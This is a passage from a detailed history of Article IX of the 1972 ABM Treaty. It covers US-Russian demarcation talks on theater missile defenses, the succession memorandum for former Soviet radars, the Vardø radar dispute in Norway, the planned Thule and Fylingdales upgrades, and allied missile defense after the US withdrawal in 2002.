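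In July 1992 Grigory Berdennikov, a senior official in the Russian Foreign Ministry, argued that the treaty restricted only national defenses and so did not cover an international one. Savelyev answered that the treaty banned ABM deployments beyond the permitted site, whoever ran them. Berdennikov's reading would also leave Article IX with very little effect, since the article deals only with placing defenses in other countries or giving them to other governments.

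It is hard to establish whether Washington asked Moscow to drop the transfer ban. At a meeting on September 21 and 22, 1992, the high-level group discussed an American proposal that, according to Podvig, would have removed most of the treaty's limits and allowed space-based defenses after ten years. A fact sheet from about the end of 1993, the Clinton Administration's *Presidential Decisions on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Theater Ballistic Missile Defenses*, lists some of the Bush proposals that Clinton was withdrawing, including five or six ABM sites, hundreds more interceptors, and satellites that could do the work of ABM radars. The transfer ban is not on the list, but the list gives only examples. In November 1991, the Heritage Foundation's *Removing the ABM Treaty Obstacle to U.S. and Soviet Defenses Against Missiles* had proposed easing the ban for allies, but this was advice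 from outside the government.

A defense shared with allies would have required changing Article IX, so the Bush administration probably meant to seek an amendment at some point. But Podvig notes that the September proposal did not mention cooperative measures, and a purely American system with more sites at home would not have required changing the article.

Clinton ended the idea by withdrawing the proposals. The Heritage Foundation's *Clinton's Failed Missile Defense Policy* blamed the withdrawal for encouraging Russian opposition to American defenses. Podvig's account suggests that the project was already weak, because the United States was never much interested in Russian technology and neither country's bureaucracy was ready for the work cooperation required.

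### Five kilometers per second

The 1972 texts implied a line between strategic and theater missiles, but it suited the 1990s poorly. The two sides understood strategic missiles to be those that the Interim Agreement limited. Among them was the SS-N-5, a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. By the speed formula used above for Arrow, a missile needs a speed of about 3.5 kilometers per second to fly that far. Any defense designed to stop missiles with a range longer than 1,400 kilometers was arguably an ABM system. By the 1990s the SS-N-5 was out of service, while China's CSS-2, a theater missile, could fly 3,500 kilometers by the Service's figure.

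A Pentagon compliance review in 1993 found that testing the Theater High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), a mobile Army system, would break the treaty as officials then understood it. That November, American negotiators in the Standing Consultative Commission proposed that a defense count as strategic only if its owner had tested it against a target moving faster than 5 kilometers per second. The CSS-2 missile reached about that speed, and modern strategic missiles reached 7 or more.

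This standard judged interceptors by their demonstrated ability. Payne, Blagovolin and colleagues (1994) defended it as verifiable in *Proliferation, Potential TMD Roles, Demarcation and ABM Treaty Compatibility*, a study done under a Pentagon missile defense contract. Satellites and other national sensors can observe a flight test, but they cannot see what an untested interceptor might do. Payne and colleagues also accused American critics of inconsistency, because in the 1970s those critics had dismissed worries about Soviet air-defense missiles on the ground that nobody had clearly seen a test against strategic targets.

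Russian negotiators rejected the rule because a defense might stop strategic missiles even if no one had tested it against one. A general would be foolish to risk nuclear war by relying on an untested defense, but planners on the other side would have to allow for the chance that it might work.

Early in 1994 the Russians proposed a much lower threshold. Any interceptor that could hit targets moving at 3 kilometers per second, or that itself flew faster than 3 kilometers per second, would count as an ABM interceptor. By the same speed formula, a target moving at 3 kilometers per second has a range of about 1,000 kilometers, the range of the Nodong-1, which North Korea had already flight-tested. A defense against longer-range missiles would therefore have been an ABM system, and Article IX would have barred it from Japan and South Korea.

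The interceptor's own speed mattered because a faster one can protect a larger area. In the same flight time, an interceptor at 4.5 kilometers per second travels 1.5 times as far as one at 3, so it can cover roughly 2.25 times the area, ignoring the time each needs to accelerate. A limit of 3 kilometers per second would have allowed THAAD's interceptor, which flew at about 2.8, but ruled out both of the Navy's candidates for a ship-based defense, which flew at between 4 and 4.8.

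In a partial concession to Russia that year, American negotiators offered to accept a speed limit of 3 kilometers per second for land-based interceptors and for ship-based ones that worked in the lower atmosphere, if the Navy could test faster models up to six times a year. Russia also wanted limits on how many theater defenses each side deployed, and where. The United States refused. This was probably the most important refusal of the talks for its allies, because Article IX gave Moscow no say over where the United States put its theater defenses, and a limit on locations would have given it one.

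The Republicans' victory in the November 1994 congressional elections made further concessions harder. Seventeen House Republicans, including Speaker Newt Gingrich, asked Clinton in January 1995 to suspend the talks, and 22 Republican senators complained that the proposed limits would extend the ABM Treaty to theater defenses. The same month the Pentagon reversed its earlier finding and declared THAAD compliant. In April it cleared the Navy's program, and the Army flew the first THAAD test. According to Podvig, Russia could only complain of "ungentlemanly behavior", because a formal charge would have been awkward while it was still negotiating the rule.

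By June 1996 the commission had finished a text on slow interceptors, and the rest of the negotiation was about fast ones. The governments planned to sign the text on October 31 but called off the ceremony at the last moment because Russia wanted to tie it to progress on fast systems. The State Department spokesman replied that this contradicted a joint statement from the month before, Disarmament Diplomacy reported. Russia's demands on fast systems included a ban on tracking or guidance satellites for theater defenses and explicit permission for nuclear-armed interceptors, which would have suited a possible Russian program. Clinton and Yeltsin reached an agreement at Helsinki in March 1997 that left the dispute over fast systems largely open.

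### What passed and what fell in the gap

The Arms Control Association's *New START II and ABM Documents* contains the texts from the Helsinki bargain. The First Agreed Statement covers interceptors with speeds of up to 3 kilometers per second. If their owner tests them only against targets with speeds of up to 5 kilometers per second and ranges of up to 3,500 kilometers, the parties "deemed" them neither tested in an ABM mode nor able to counter strategic missiles. The two limits on targets nearly coincide. A missile with a speed of 5 kilometers per second has a calculated range of about 3,200 kilometers, so the speed limit would usually have applied first.

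The Second Agreed Statement covers faster interceptors. It sets the same limits on test targets and bans space-based interceptors for theater defense, but it does not deem systems that meet the limits compliant with the 1972 treaty. Each state had to decide for itself whether its system complied, and the others could question the decision in the commission.

THAAD's interceptor flies at 2.8 kilometers per second. If the Army tested it against a target with a range of 3,000 kilometers and a speed of about 4.9 kilometers per second, all three numbers would be under the limits, and Russia could not have called THAAD an ABM system. Neither statement mentions Article IX, but Article II made the scope of the transfer ban depend on an interceptor's ABM role and testing. The United States could therefore have stationed THAAD in Germany, sold it to Japan and sent either country the manufacturing drawings.

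Navy Theater Wide, the ship-based program that Japan later joined, was to use an interceptor flying at just under 4.5 kilometers per second. The system could have been tested within every limit in the Second Agreed Statement and still had no protection from a charge under Article VI. The Pentagon had certified that it complied with the treaty, and the State Department maintained in fact sheets printed in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Agreements on ABM & START Treaties* (1997) that the new agreements did not change that finding. But Russia had not accepted the certification. If Russia had persuaded other governments that Navy Theater Wide was an ABM system, the joint work with Japan would have looked like a breach of Article IX and Agreed Statement G.

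| | THAAD | Navy Theater Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor speed | About 2.8 km/s | Just under 4.5 km/s |
| Statement that applies | First | Second |
| Fastest test target allowed | 5 km/s | 5 km/s |
| Result if the tests stay within the limits | All parties treat it as outside the ABM limits | The United States judges its own compliance |
| Tracking data from satellites and other outside sensors | Allowed | No agreed answer |
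| Basing with allies or sale to them | Allowed | Open to challenge |

The treatment of outside sensors had large practical effects. Spring (1998), in *The Clinton Administration's Dangerous ABM Agreements*, calculated that outside data would quadruple the area THAAD could protect against a 3,000-kilometer missile and cut the cost of defending a circle of 500-kilometer radius from about $10 billion to $4 billion. The Clinton administration had decided in 1995 that giving the Navy system the same kind of data would violate the treaty. Spring blamed the Second Agreed Statement for locking this in. The statement cannot have caused the decision, which came earlier and rested on the 1972 text, but Spring was right that the slow systems had a guarantee on this point and the fast ones had none.

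Two principles in the preamble to the Second Agreed Statement would have affected deployments with allies. The parties would not deploy theater defenses for use against each other, and the number and location of a party's defenses would match the theater missiles "confronting that Party". A literal reader could have asked whether an American battery in Turkey protected the United States from anything. Washington would have answered that its troops there faced Iraqi or Iranian missiles, and nothing in the text would have settled the argument. The principles did not apply to an ally that bought THAAD and ran it alone, because that ally was not a party.

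The parties also agreed to exchange information about THAAD, Navy Theater Wide and the Russian-made S-300V. Each party would announce tests against ballistic targets ten days ahead. It would also state an upper limit on the potential of every radar involved, using the 1972 measure of power times antenna area.

### Soviet radars in other countries

When the Soviet Union dissolved, it had early-warning radars at two places in Ukraine and one each in Latvia, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan. Its ABM test range, Sary Shagan, was also in Kazakhstan, and its only working ABM site was at Moscow. Russia was the obvious successor, but if it alone had taken the Soviet Union's place in the treaty, its "national territory" would not have included those radars or the test range.

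The Congressional Research Service wrote that each facility would then have been inconsistent with the treaty. That is too sweeping for the old warning radars. Article VI restricted only those deployed after 1972, which was also the American argument for keeping the stations at Thule and Fylingdales, and Article IX did not cover warning radars because they were not ABM components. The serious problems were at Baranovichi and Sary Shagan. Russia was building a warning radar near Baranovichi, in Belarus, and a new one on foreign soil would have broken Article VI. The ABM launchers and radars at Sary Shagan were now in a foreign country, and leaving them to Kazakhstan would have been a transfer. The United States had faced a similar problem at Kwajalein since 1986, so it was in a poor position to be strict about the range.

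At a conference in Bishkek in 1992, twelve of the fifteen former republics jointly took on the Soviet Union's treaty obligations. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania stayed out because they considered that they had never belonged to the Soviet Union. In late 1993 the United States proposed opening the ABM Treaty to any former republic that wanted to join. The Pentagon had argued for a shorter list because it expected to want amendments later, and each additional party would make them harder to get. The State Department won that argument, but only Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took part in the talks, so the final text named those four.

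### How the succession memorandum applied Article IX

The Memorandum of Understanding on Succession dealt with the two halves of Article IX separately. For the ban on deployment abroad, Article IV of the memorandum redefined "national territory" as the combined territories of the four successor states. Russian launchers at Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, would have been inside the national territory. The "periphery" became the outer edge of the combined area, so a west-facing radar in Belarus would have been on the periphery and legal.

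Article VII of the memorandum provided that Article IX and Agreed Statement G "shall not apply to transfers between or among the USSR Successor States". Russia could have given Ukraine an ABM radar, or the plans for one, but could not have given either to Latvia, Azerbaijan or Iran. Ukraine could not have passed them on to states outside the group, because it too would have been bound by Article IX. The four successor states together could have only one ABM site and 15 test launchers, and the memorandum kept Moscow as "the capital". Kazakhstan could therefore have received interceptors but could have deployed them only at the shared site or the test range.

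This exemption restored the situation of 1972, when shipping a radar from Moscow to Kiev was an internal Soviet matter. It also gave four independent countries a right that American allies did not have, since the United States still could not send ABM blueprints to Canada. But no provision required a country that later left the treaty to return the components and blueprints it had received.

The radars in Latvia and Azerbaijan were outside the combined territory. Article V of the memorandum allowed the successor states to keep using a facility "currently located" in a country that was not a party, if that country consented and the use was consistent with the treaty. The 1972 treaty did not mention a host's consent. The memorandum covered only existing facilities and did not expressly allow Russia to build a new radar on an old site, a right the United States had claimed in Greenland.

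| Facility | Country | Status under the memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Two radar stations | Ukraine | Inside the combined territory |
| One radar station and the Sary Shagan range | Kazakhstan | Inside the combined territory |
| New radar at Baranovichi, under construction | Belarus | Inside the combined territory, on its edge |
| Skrunda radar | Latvia | Outside; use with Latvia's consent |
| Gabala radar | Azerbaijan | Outside; use with Azerbaijan's consent |

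In practice, the host governments decided what happened to these two radars, and the treaty had little effect. Russia had an agreement with Latvia to run Skrunda until August 31, 1998. Work on the radar at Baranovichi, in Belarus, was behind schedule, and Russian officials said early that year that they needed an extension. Latvia did not grant one, and Skrunda shut down on the agreed date, leaving a gap in Russia's northwestern warning coverage until the Belarusian radar was ready. Azerbaijan let Russia keep using Gabala. Russia gave it up in 2012, a decade after the treaty ended, when the two governments failed to agree on the rent.

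### The case for the agreements and the objections in Congress

The Clinton administration presented the agreements as necessary for further nuclear cuts. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said at the signing that they should clear the way for the Russian parliament, the Duma, to approve START II, the 1993 treaty that would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 strategic warheads. Officials in Moscow had said that Russia would stop reducing its missiles if the United States built a nationwide defense. The administration also argued that the agreements would not hamper any of the six main American theater programs. Five of them, including THAAD and MEADS, came under the First Agreed Statement, and the administration had already found that the sixth, Navy Theater Wide, complied with the treaty.

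Some arms control analysts thought the agreements conceded too much. An interceptor that works against a target at 5 kilometers per second does not suddenly fail at 7, so a defense that performed well just below 5 would keep some ability against faster missiles. The analysts also objected to the promise not to pose a "realistic threat" to the other side's strategic forces. That phrase suggested a judgment about whole arsenals, whereas the 1972 treaty had forbidden giving even one theater interceptor the ability to stop one strategic missile. Payne and colleagues had answered the point about capability in 1994, when they argued that THAAD had little or no ability to defend even itself against a modern strategic missile. Their argument was fair for THAAD but does not apply to a faster ship-based interceptor.

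Most critics in Congress wanted a national missile defense, and some thought the treaty had lapsed when the Soviet Union dissolved. An agreement naming new parties would have removed that argument. Critics also feared that the Pentagon would make theater defenses less capable to avoid disputes with Russia. Some, including Spring, treated 3 kilometers per second as a limit on interceptor speed, but it only determined which of the two agreed statements applied.

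Spring had two further objections to the succession memorandum. One was that its four partners could outvote the United States, but the commission's new rules required consensus, which ruled this out. Payne and colleagues had raised a stronger version of the worry, that each added party would make later changes to the treaty harder. John Holum, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, testified that the three smaller states had not complicated the talks on theater defenses. But those talks had taken nearly four years, and an amendment allowing an American national defense would have been much more contentious.

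Spring's other objection was that 11 former Soviet republics would be free to build any ABM system they liked. This was true, as it was of France or Japan. But Article IX would still have barred Russia, the republics' most likely supplier, from helping them.

### Why the agreements never took effect

The succession memorandum required ratification or approval by all five governments, and the two Agreed Statements could enter into force only along with it, so any one government could keep all three documents from taking effect.

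The administration at first hoped to avoid submitting the memorandum to the Senate. It argued that the president decides who succeeds to a dissolved state's treaties and that the memorandum left the treaty's limits unchanged. Many in Congress replied that changing the territory and borders to which a treaty applies is a substantive change. The waiver in Article VII supports their case, because it removed an obligation that would otherwise have bound four separate states. In 1997 the Senate made submission of the memorandum a condition of its approval of an unrelated agreement on conventional forces in Europe. The administration did not have the votes to defeat the condition, so Clinton agreed to submit the memorandum. He had already promised in March to submit the statements on theater defenses.

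Clinton then chose to wait for the Duma to approve START II, which it did in April 2000. But Russian legislators had tied their approval to the New York agreements. According to Podvig, their draft resolution barred the exchange of START II ratification documents until the agreements on theater defenses and succession had been ratified. The nuclear cuts now depended on the U.S. Senate, where Republicans had a majority and many of them wanted to end the ABM Treaty.

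By this time the administration was also asking Russia for a further amendment to allow a national missile defense. *Leaked Documents Detail U.S. ABM Strategy* (Boese, 2000) reports that senior Senate Republicans warned Clinton that the kind of agreement he proposed was unlikely to win approval. Sending the 1997 texts to the same senators would have risked a defeat that ended the treaty immediately. Clinton never submitted them, according to *Nuclear Arms Control*, a Congressional Research Service brief of June 2002, and his successor considered the treaty out of date.

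The identity of the other party to the treaty remained unsettled. *President Clinton's Contradictory Policy on the ABM Treaty* (Spring, 1998) compares two of Clinton's letters. In November 1997, the president described the treaty's status as "unsettled" and acknowledged that an arrangement with Russia alone would need substantive changes. In May 1998, he wrote that Russia was "clearly" a party. If Russia was the only other party, the Sary Shagan range in Kazakhstan was abroad, and Article IX applied to the equipment there. Neither Washington nor Moscow had any interest in pressing the point, and Russia kept using the range by agreement with Kazakhstan.

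## The Norwegian radar, national missile defense and the end of the ban

In June 1998, while the New York agreements awaited a Senate vote that was never held, the U.S. Air Force gave Raytheon $23.5 million to dismantle a radar called HAVE STARE at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California and rebuild it in Vardø, an Arctic island town in northeastern Norway about 40 miles from the Russian border. The Norwegian intelligence service named it Globus II. Russian officials said the move violated the ABM Treaty. The Clinton administration also wanted to use the warning radars at Thule and Fylingdales for a national missile defense, which by its own proposal would have required an exemption from Article IX. President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty before the United States and Russia settled either dispute.

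### From Vandenberg to Vardø

HAVE STARE has a steerable dish 27 meters across under a protective dome. Raytheon wrote that its original job was to collect intelligence on ballistic missiles and that tracking satellites had come second, according to a company page reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *A GLOBUS II / HAVE STARE Sourcebook* (2013). Its main advantage over other American radars was fine detail. A radar can separate two objects along its line of sight only if the distance between them exceeds its range resolution:

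range resolution = speed of light ÷ (2 × signal bandwidth)

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the range resolution at 10 to 15 centimeters for HAVE STARE and 5 to 10 meters for American warning radars, according to Sellevåg in *New radar in Vardo makes Norway bomb target*. These figures imply a bandwidth of at least 1 gigahertz for HAVE STARE and only 15 to 30 megahertz for the warning radars. A two-meter warhead appears as a single point to a warning radar, but HAVE STARE divides its length into 13 to 20 segments, which may be enough to tell it from a decoy.

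Missile defense planners needed that ability, and they used HAVE STARE to study it. A contract notice of May 1997 called the radar the "X-Band surrogate", a stand-in for the tracking radar that a national defense would need. The contractor was to collect data from launches at Vandenberg and add software for classifying objects. The Air Force also planned tests in which the warning radar at Beale Air Force Base would find a target and hand it to HAVE STARE. In June 1996 Rear Admiral Richard West, the acting head of the Pentagon's missile defense office, had told Congress that the national system could use the radar "if needed".

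Norwegian officials mostly described the radar as a way to track some 9,500 objects in orbit, nearly all of them dead satellites and debris. Inge Sellevåg, a science reporter at the newspaper Bergens Tidende, doubted this and traced the radar to Vandenberg. In May 1998 the Norwegian defense minister confirmed to parliament that Globus II was standing at an American base, but afterward he could not give the radar's American name, Bergens Tidende reported. An American spokesman said that Norway was getting a different radar of the same type, but *How A Storm Spread A Cold War Chill* (Higgins, 2000) reports that there was only one.

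Tracking satellites was a real purpose of the radar, because the Air Force had few radars that could reach high orbits. Postol and a Russian general both objected that a station near the equator would do this better. The geometry supports their objection, since a geostationary satellite seen from Vardø, at 70 degrees north, never rises more than about 11 degrees above the horizon.

The same geometry weakens evidence that impressed many people in the town. In the winter after the radar arrived, a storm tore off its dome, and the editor of the local paper photographed the dish facing Russia. Tom Rykken, a senior Norwegian intelligence official, called that a coincidence. He may well have been right, because a dish following high satellites from Vardø has to point low and roughly south, and the land due south of Vardø is Russia. But Rykken conceded that the radar had an intelligence mission.

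### The Russian complaint and Norway's guarantee

Russia was slow to protest. Its embassy in Oslo sent the Norwegian defense ministry a list of questions in 1998, and American and Russian officials discussed the radar for about 18 months, according to Becker's *Russians Challenge U.S. Over Radar in Norway* (2000). The Russian Foreign Ministry made the formal charge on April 18, 2000, in its *Statement by Official Spokesman for the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2000). The ministry said that the United States had used HAVE STARE in tests of strategic missile defenses, that the treaty forbade deploying "such a radar" outside American territory, and that Norway could become "an accomplice" to a violation.

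The statement cites no article, but this was a better Article IX argument than any the Soviet Union had made about Thule. Under Article II, a radar "of a type tested in an ABM mode" was an ABM component wherever it stood. American procurement notices linked HAVE STARE to missile defense tests, whereas nobody had shown that the United States had tested a radar of Thule's type with interceptors.

The weak point was what counted as such a test. In 1972 the American delegation had said that a radar qualified if it measured a target on a strategic missile's path during reentry. Missiles from Vandenberg normally come down thousands of kilometers away in the Pacific, so HAVE STARE could not have tracked their reentry. The planned tests with Beale, which involved vehicles imitating an incoming attack, would have been more of a problem, but the published notices don't show that they took place before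 the radar left. Podvig said in 1998 that the radar was "not YET an ABM-radar" but could become one through testing, according to *Russia fears the Vardo radar* (Sellevåg, 1998). His later view, that the available data proved neither a violation nor compliance, seems right. The Moscow arms control center where he worked published it in *Vardo Radar* (2001).

The Americans could also use two gaps in the treaty. The power limit in Agreed Statement F applied only to phased arrays, and HAVE STARE is a dish. And the treaty did not restrict where a party put a radar for tracking satellites. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist on the treaty, told Sellevåg that this "space-tracking loophole" was fairly broad and that Washington would simply cite it unless Russia or Norway pressed hard.

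In the Norwegian Ministry of Defence's *The Globus II Radar and Norwegian Surveillance Activities in the North* (2000), Defense Minister Eldbjørg Løwer responded in February 2000 that the radar was technically unsuited to missile defense, that the agreement with Washington gave it other tasks, and that it fully complied with the treaty. In June the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, proposed during a visit to Norway that experts from both countries inspect it together. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Focuses Attention on Norwegian Radar Facility*, his Norwegian counterpart, Thorbjørn Jagland, refused and offered a guarantee that nobody would use the radar to undermine the treaty. Cole (2000) noted in *Strategic Weapons* that by mid-July Norway had also turned down a Russian proposal to run the radar jointly.

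Norway's refusal to admit inspectors compares poorly with the American decision in 1990 to let Soviet experts into Thule and Fylingdales. But Norway had a reason to refuse, because Russia was its main intelligence target and Russian engineers inside the station could have learned what it could detect. Norway's guarantee was still weaker than it sounded. The operating agreement between Norway and the U.S. Space Command, about 50 pages long, was classified. Only the United States had obligations under Article IX, so Russia had no legal means of holding Norway to its promise. In July the Norwegian chief of defense, Sigurd Frisvold, reportedly favored studying Norwegian participation in the American missile defense plans, and the Russian Foreign Ministry said that this cast doubt on every earlier assurance.

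### Whose radar was it?

Who controlled the radar mattered little under Article IX, although Norwegian officials stressed that Norwegians did. If HAVE STARE was an ABM component, the United States broke the article either way, by deploying it abroad if it stayed American or by transferring it if it became Norwegian. If it was not a component, the article did not apply. Control did matter under Article VI, which left Norway free to run its own warning radar on its own coast.

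An Air Force base newspaper wrote in 2005 that the United States owned the radar and Norway operated and controlled it. But we can infer little about the radar's use from its ownership, because a lender may have no say in what a borrower does.

The best evidence about the crew comes from the Norwegian parliament's committee that oversees the secret services, which inspected the station in 2002 and 2006 with an outside technical expert. American requests went to a Norwegian operator, who had to start each task by hand, and nobody could run the radar remotely, so Norway could in practice refuse any request. However, the committee was checking compliance with a Norwegian rule on national control, not with the ABM Treaty, and a Norwegian operator can perform a task for an American purpose. The committee also called the radar unsuited to missile defense, which is hard to reconcile with the American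 papers that listed it as a possible support radar.

The radar's stated purpose is a poor guide, because the two governments could agree to change it. Rykken told Bergens Tidende (2000) that using the radar for anything beyond space surveillance would require renegotiating the whole agreement, and that this was unlikely. According to the Air Force's program papers, HAVE STARE would keep its "original design features and their inherent potential to support other missions".

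The radar's data link probably matters most. A long-range missile flies for about half an hour, so a defense can use a radar's tracks only if they arrive within minutes. Runar Todok, a political adviser in the Norwegian defense ministry, told Sellevåg that the radar would not send data in real time and so could not serve a missile defense. If that was true and remained so, the radar could not be part of a working defense, whoever owned it. Yet Norwegian staff were already due to release its satellite data to the Cheyenne Mountain complex in Colorado, where the Pentagon also planned to put the command center of a national defense. The radar might have needed little more than a faster line and new software to serve that defense, and satellite photographs would not show either change.

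Slow data could still help a defense. Postol argued that the radar could build a library of "fingerprints" of Russian warheads and decoys that engineers could use to design American interceptors. The treaty did not forbid this, and its verification rules depended on each side watching the other's missiles. General Vladimir Yakovlev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, came close to conceding the legal point in the spring of 2000, when he said that the radar was not part of any missile defense but could help improve one.

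Two comparisons were awkward for Washington. Schwartz, the analyst who had criticized the Thule radar in 1986, said that the United States would certainly raise serious questions if Russia put a similar system in Cuba. A Russian general complained to The Moscow Times, in *Russia Says U.S. Radar Violates ABM Treaty*, that the Americans had made Moscow abandon Krasnoyarsk. Unlike the dish at Vardø, Krasnoyarsk was a phased array and needed an exception. The distinction is legally sound, but it does not address the worry that a radar described as a satellite tracker might have another use.

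### Exempting Thule and Fylingdales from Article IX

The national missile defense that Clinton was considering would have started with 100 interceptors in Alaska, intended to stop a few missiles from North Korea, Iran or Iraq. Warheads from the Middle East would approach the eastern United States over Europe and the North Atlantic, out of view of any radar in Alaska. The plan therefore called for upgrading five existing warning radars, at Thule, at Fylingdales, at Clear in Alaska, and in California and Massachusetts. These radars would find each warhead and track it well enough to send an interceptor toward it, while a new X-band radar in Alaska would distinguish warheads from decoys.

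In 1988 the Reagan administration defended the new radars at Thule and Fylingdales on the grounds that they were not ABM radars. The Clinton plan would have made them ABM radars, and American negotiators accepted this. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Draft Protocol to the ABM Treaty and Associated 'Talking Points'* reproduces the papers that the negotiators gave Russia in January 2000, retranslated from a Russian copy obtained by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Washington neither confirmed nor denied that the papers were genuine.

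Article II(b) of the draft would have let each country enable its existing warning radars "to perform ABM radar functions", notwithstanding Article VI(a), which banned giving non-ABM radars the ability to counter strategic missiles, and Article IX. The drafters would not have needed to mention Article IX unless they thought that an upgraded radar at Thule would be an ABM component abroad. Its inclusion is the clearest American statement of how the article applied to radars in allied countries.

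The exemption was narrow:

| | Under the 1972 treaty | Under the draft protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Thule and Fylingdales guiding interceptors | Barred | Allowed |
| A new X-band tracking radar in Greenland or Britain | Barred | Barred, since the one extra radar had to be on national territory |
| Interceptors in an allied country | Barred | Barred |
| Giving an ally ABM components or blueprints | Barred | Barred |
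| Vardø guiding interceptors | Barred | Barred unless it counted as a warning radar |

The exemption in the last row would have covered only warning radars that existed on December 1, 1999. To use it for Vardø, the United States would have had to call the radar there a warning radar, and placing a warning radar in Norway in 1999 would have violated Article VI(b). The exemption would also have let Russia convert its rented radar at Gabala, in Azerbaijan, into an ABM radar.

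An annex offered the Russians much more verification than the 1972 treaty had. It included annual declarations, inspections at short notice, and advance notice of interceptor launches. Each side would have declared the coordinates of its warning radars, but the routine inspections covered only the interceptor region. Either side could ask for a special visit elsewhere, and the other could refuse and suggest an alternative. The annex did not mention the consent of a host country, though Denmark or Britain would surely have expected to be asked before Russian inspectors arrived.

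In an accompanying statement, the Americans also told the Russians that they expected to add more interceptors, more radars and a second site if the threat grew. They added that later talks "may thus include a reconsideration of Article IX and Agreed Statement G", because the response to the threat might require international cooperation. This appears to be the first time the United States formally raised loosening the ban on working with allies on strategic defenses, though it did not yet ask Russia to agree.

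### Why Russia refused

The United States argued that Russia had nothing to fear. With several interceptors fired at each target, 100 interceptors would stop at most 20 to 25 warheads with simple decoys, and Russia could deliver at least several hundred warheads even after a surprise attack. This calculation was fair for the first phase, but Russian officials were worried about what could follow it.

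The American talking points of 2000 gave them grounds by saying that the speed of building interceptors, "not radars", was now the key factor preventing rapid expansion. The 1972 limits on large radars had rested on the long time it took to build them. If the talking points were right, upgrading five radars, two of them in allied countries, would have used up the warning time that the treaty's drafters had counted on. The paper answered that new silos would still take years and that Congress debated its budgets in public.

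Russian Foreign Minister Ivanov told a United Nations conference on April 25 that keeping the treaty "without any modifications" was a condition for further disarmament talks, according to Boese. President Vladimir Putin threatened to leave all nuclear and conventional arms control treaties if the United States left the ABM Treaty. Twenty-five Republican senators, by contrast, wrote to Clinton that a single site could not protect the United States.

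On September 1, 2000, Clinton left the decision to his successor. One of his reasons was that key parts of the system would be on the territory of allies, whose support the United States would need and who wanted to preserve the treaty.

### How cooperation with allies became an argument for withdrawal

Bush turned the point about allies into an argument against the treaty. In a speech on May 1, 2001, he said that no treaty was in America's interest if it prohibited "promising technology to defend ourselves, our friends and our allies". On December 13 he gave six months' notice of withdrawal to all four successor states named in the 1997 memorandum. When the treaty ended on June 13, 2002, Bush called working with other countries on missile defense "an important task which the ABM Treaty prohibited".

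Bush's claim was true of strategic defenses but misleading about others. Arrow, MEADS and the Japanese research had gone ahead under the treaty. No ally had asked to buy a defense against intercontinental missiles, and several European governments had urged Washington to stay in the treaty. The best support for his claim was the unsettled status of fast interceptors such as Navy Theater Wide, because the Pentagon could not be sure that its work with Japan would stay lawful once the interceptor improved.

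The administration probably withdrew more because of the treaty's other articles than because of Article IX. In October 2001 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld postponed tests in which radars not built for missile defense, including one on a ship, would have tracked strategic targets and interceptors, which raised questions under Articles V and VI. Article I forbade the nationwide defense itself, and on June 15, 2002, two days after the treaty ended, contractors broke ground for interceptor silos at Fort Greely, Alaska. If the administration had wanted only to share defenses with allies, it could have asked Russia to amend Article IX, as Clinton's negotiators had foreseen. The point about allies was more useful abroad, where it let Washington present the withdrawal as a benefit to the countries that disliked it.

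Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia. He did not carry out his threat against every other treaty, though Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II the day after the ABM Treaty ended.

### The hosts' terms

In December 2002, six months after the treaty ended, the United States formally asked Britain and Denmark for permission to upgrade the two radars. Both governments had put off the question for years, Britain by saying that Washington had not asked. Because the treaty was no longer in force, neither had to decide whether to help an ally break an agreement with Russia.

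Britain quickly agreed to the request, which Defense Secretary Geoff Hoon announced in February 2003. In June the two countries signed a memorandum that gave Britain access to American missile defense work. The House of Commons Defence Committee supported the upgrade but complained that the Ministry of Defence had cut short the public debate.

Denmark took longer because it made Greenland's consent a condition. Secretary of State Colin Powell publicly requested the upgrade on December 18, 2002. Kristensen explains that it involved little more than new software. The 1951 defense agreement hardly obliged Washington to ask, and after doing so it stayed out of the argument. The Danish government published a White Paper saying that the system was for use against small attacks by rogue states and would not upset the balance with Russia. Hans Enoksen, the head of Greenland's home-rule government,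 said the upgrade must not threaten world peace or start a new arms race.

Kristensen argues that Greenland's politicians always cared less about the missiles than about getting a new defense agreement with Greenland as an equal partner, more influence over foreign policy and financial compensation. The history of the base gave them leverage. Denmark had removed the Inughuit in 1953 and had secretly allowed American nuclear weapons at Thule while denying it in public. Any sign in 2003 that Copenhagen was withholding information reminded people of both.

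The result was the Igaliku Agreement, which amended the 1951 agreement. Denmark, Greenland and the United States signed it on August 6, 2004, and it entered into force that day, according to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement amending and supplementing the agreement of April 27, 1951* (2004). The United States agreed to "consult with and inform" Denmark and Greenland before making significant changes to its military operations or facilities in Greenland. This gave Greenland a formal role that it never had under the ABM Treaty, but not a veto.

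### Allied missile defense since 2002

After Article IX ended, the limits on sharing missile defenses came from American export law, allied politics and money. Several later projects would have broken the article, and others would have led to disputes over it.

| Date | Event | Position under Article IX |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 and 2004 | Britain, Denmark and Greenland accept upgraded radars | Barred |
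| 2006 | The United States and Japan start joint development of the SM-3 Block IIA, a larger ship-based interceptor | Disputed, like the earlier research |
| August 2008 | Poland agrees to host ten interceptors for use against long-range missiles | Barred |
| September 2009 | President Barack Obama cancels them in favor of shorter-range defenses | None needed |
| May 2016 | An American interceptor site opens at Deveselu, Romania | Allowed as a theater defense, if tested only as one |
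| November 2020 | An SM-3 Block IIA destroys a target built to resemble an intercontinental missile | Makes every interceptor of that type an ABM component |
| November 2024 | A second American site opens at Redzikowo, Poland | The same as in Romania, until it uses the Block IIA |

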